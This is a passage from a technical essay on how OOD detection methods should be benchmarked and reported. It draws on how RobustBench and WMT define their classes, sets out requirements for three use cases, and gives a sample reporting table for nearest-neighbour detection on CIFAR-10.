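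RobustBench ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images they still classify correctly under adversarial attack. The original paper, *RobustBench* (2020), limited which models could enter but left open the possibility of loosening the limits later. The leaderboard has a yes-or-no column for extra data. Four of its CIFAR-10 entries use the same network design, WideResNet-70-16, which makes their data easier to compare.

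| Training images beyond CIFAR-10 | Marked as extra data | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None noted | no | 57.14 |
| Real images | yes | 65.87 |
| 100 million synthetic images | no | 66.10 |
| 50 million synthetic images from a newer generator | no | 70.69 |

The training recipes also differ, so the images may not explain the whole gap. But the mark puts the bottom row in the same category as the top one, even though the bottom row's benefit looks more like that of extra data. The overall leader on RobustBench, which scores 73.71%, is also marked "no" for extra data, although it trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. The first entry with neither extra data nor a note about synthetic images ranks 38th, with 58.09%.

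The "no" is defensible if the generator learned only from CIFAR-10, because then nobody collected any new pictures. But the developers still need computing power to generate the synthetic images and train on them. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues also investigate whether these images resemble the test images closely enough to inflate the scores. RobustBench states the number of synthetic images in a note under each entry, so readers can find what the column leaves out. OOD benchmarks will need similar notes as more methods make their outliers with image generators.

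The rules for a class can change over time, as they have in machine translation. WMT, an annual conference, has long run a constrained track that limits what entrants may use. WMT's *Translation Task* (2022) allowed constrained systems to use the training data that the organisers provided and any language model released before February 2022. The next set of rules, in WMT's *Shared Task*, allowed only listed data and listed pretrained models. Tom Kocmi, one of the organisers, announced the five permitted model families after a poll of participants, so no single entrant defined the class.

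Fewer teams then entered the constrained track. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2023) reported the decline in *Findings of the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT23)* and planned to rethink the track's definition and incentives. WMT (2024) tried three tracks, and WMT (2025) went back to two. In the current rules, WMT (2026) no longer restricts training data. A constrained system must have fewer than 20 billion parameters, and its developers must release it for others to use. They must also fill in a questionnaire about the model, or the organisers won't accept the system.

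The constrained class changed from limiting data to limiting model size and secrecy, presumably because large pretrained models had made the old limit impractical. Pretrained networks such as CLIP make the label "no outlier data" similarly hard to apply. A benchmark has to date its classes and revise them, and a state-of-the-art result under old rules may not mean much under new ones.

WMT also has a sensible way to choose an overall winner. It compares constrained systems only with one another and unconstrained systems with all entries. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) named Shy-hunyuan-MT the best constrained system and Gemini 2.5 Pro the best overall. Readers could see both winners together and didn't have to guess how much the constraint hurt performance.

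For OOD detection, a similar combination seems best. Benchmark maintainers would define a few broad classes, and researchers would report quantities within each class, including training time and the number of settings they tried. A state-of-the-art claim would name the best method in its class and the best one outside it. Researchers who propose a new loss would also test it with the same add-ons as the ordinary loss. The Pareto front could then rule out clearly inferior methods, and developers would decide for themselves how much each requirement matters when choosing among the rest.

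### Three uses, three sets of prices

A company that buys a finished classifier it can't retrain can't use Outlier Exposure, RotPred or LogitNorm, which all require training. Its remaining options depend mainly on what the supplier gives it access to. If the supplier exposes only class probabilities, the company can't use nearest neighbours either. If the supplier exposes features but keeps the training images private, the company would have to use its own pictures of the trained classes to fill the store of features that nearest neighbours searches.

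The company may also not know how the supplier trained the network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* found no detector that was best on every training recipe, so state-of-the-art results on an ordinary ResNet are weak evidence that a detector will be the best on this network. The company should run several detectors on the purchased network, using its own ID images and several kinds of OOD images. It should reserve one kind of OOD image for the final test and choose the detector without it.

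A team that trains its own classifier can give much less weight to a retraining requirement, because it has to train a network anyway. A recipe that takes five times as long still adds to its training time. Accuracy and speed matter more to this team, since they affect every input for as long as the system runs.

The most useful evidence for such a team is a comparison of training losses that uses the same score for each. *RankOOD* applies MSP, the maximum logit, energy and generalised entropy to networks trained in the ordinary way and to networks trained with the new loss, and reports that the new training raises AUROC by at least 1.5%. This is better evidence for the loss than the ranking of complete detectors, because the team can keep whichever low-compute score it prefers.

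The team should also consider what its users' pictures will look like. OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, in which the detector should also accept corrupted and restyled ID pictures, is much harder than the standard one. On ImageNet-1K, MSP's near-OOD AUROC falls from 76.02% in the standard test to 60.79% in the full-spectrum test. In the full-spectrum test, AugMix raised classification accuracy from 54.35% to 57.46% and the AUROC of SHE from 61.21% to 69.66%. AugMix needs no outlier data and adds no computation after training, so most teams that train their own network should probably try it before more elaborate methods.

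Requirements are different again for a medical device with known failure types. Suppose the developers of a chest X-ray system know that it sometimes receives scans of other body parts, upside-down images and scans with metal objects in view. They can collect examples of each type, so they have no reason to avoid outlier data or tuning on OOD images. Excluding methods that use outlier data would remove some of their best options. Speed may matter little, but a loss of accuracy matters a lot because it affects ordinary patients.

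The requirement that collected failures match future ones needs the most scrutiny here. To check it, the developers could train once with all the known types and then again leaving out each type in turn, testing each time on new examples of the missing type. With six types, this takes six more training runs. The first result estimates how well the device catches known failures, and the other six give a rough idea of how it would handle an unlisted type. The developers should report both. They should also test the detector on ordinary scans from a new machine, which it should accept.

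### A reporting template

A report on a detector can fit in one table. This example uses OpenOOD's results for nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact method | Distance to the kth nearest training image, with features scaled to length 1 |
| Base classifier | ResNet-18, cross-entropy loss, 100 passes over the data |
| Test | OpenOOD v1.5, CIFAR-10 near-OOD (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet) |
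| Result | AUROC of 90.64%, standard deviation of 0.20 over three training runs |
| Class, and who defined it | Post-hoc methods, defined by OpenOOD; 20 methods compared |
| Outlier data in training | None |
| Tuning data | 1,000 ID images, and 1,000 OOD images from 20 classes not in the test |
| Set-up cost | No retraining; stores 25.6 million numbers |
| Detection cost | Slow on ImageNet (ResNet-50, batches of 200, one graphics processor); no timing on CIFAR |
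| Change in accuracy | None |
| Best results with fewer requirements | Relative Mahalanobis, 89.80% (not named among the slow methods); MSP, 88.03% (nothing extra) |
| Best results with more requirements | RotPred, 92.68% (retraining); Outlier Exposure, 94.82% (retraining and outlier data) |
| Where the advantage disappears | CIFAR-100 near-OOD: 80.18%, against 80.27% for MSP |

Researchers are most likely to leave out the last three rows, which prevent most of the misunderstandings. The rows on simpler and more demanding methods show how much additional requirements improve results. The final row keeps readers from mistaking a result on one dataset for a general one.

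A justified claim based on this table could read:

Nearest neighbours has the highest mean AUROC (90.64% over three training runs) of the 20 post-hoc methods that Zhang and colleagues compared on OpenOOD v1.5's CIFAR-10 near-OOD test. It leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged and needs no outlier data for training, but it stores features from all 50,000 training images, and OpenOOD tuned it with 1,000 OOD images from classes outside the test. RotPred (92.68%) and Outlier Exposure (94.82%) score higher but require retraining the classifier, and Outlier Exposure also requires outlier data. On CIFAR-100, nearest neighbours does no better than MSP.

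An abstract has less room, but it can still include the class of methods compared and the test used, as in "Nearest neighbours has the highest AUROC of 20 post-hoc methods on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 near-OOD test, although methods that retrain the classifier score higher."
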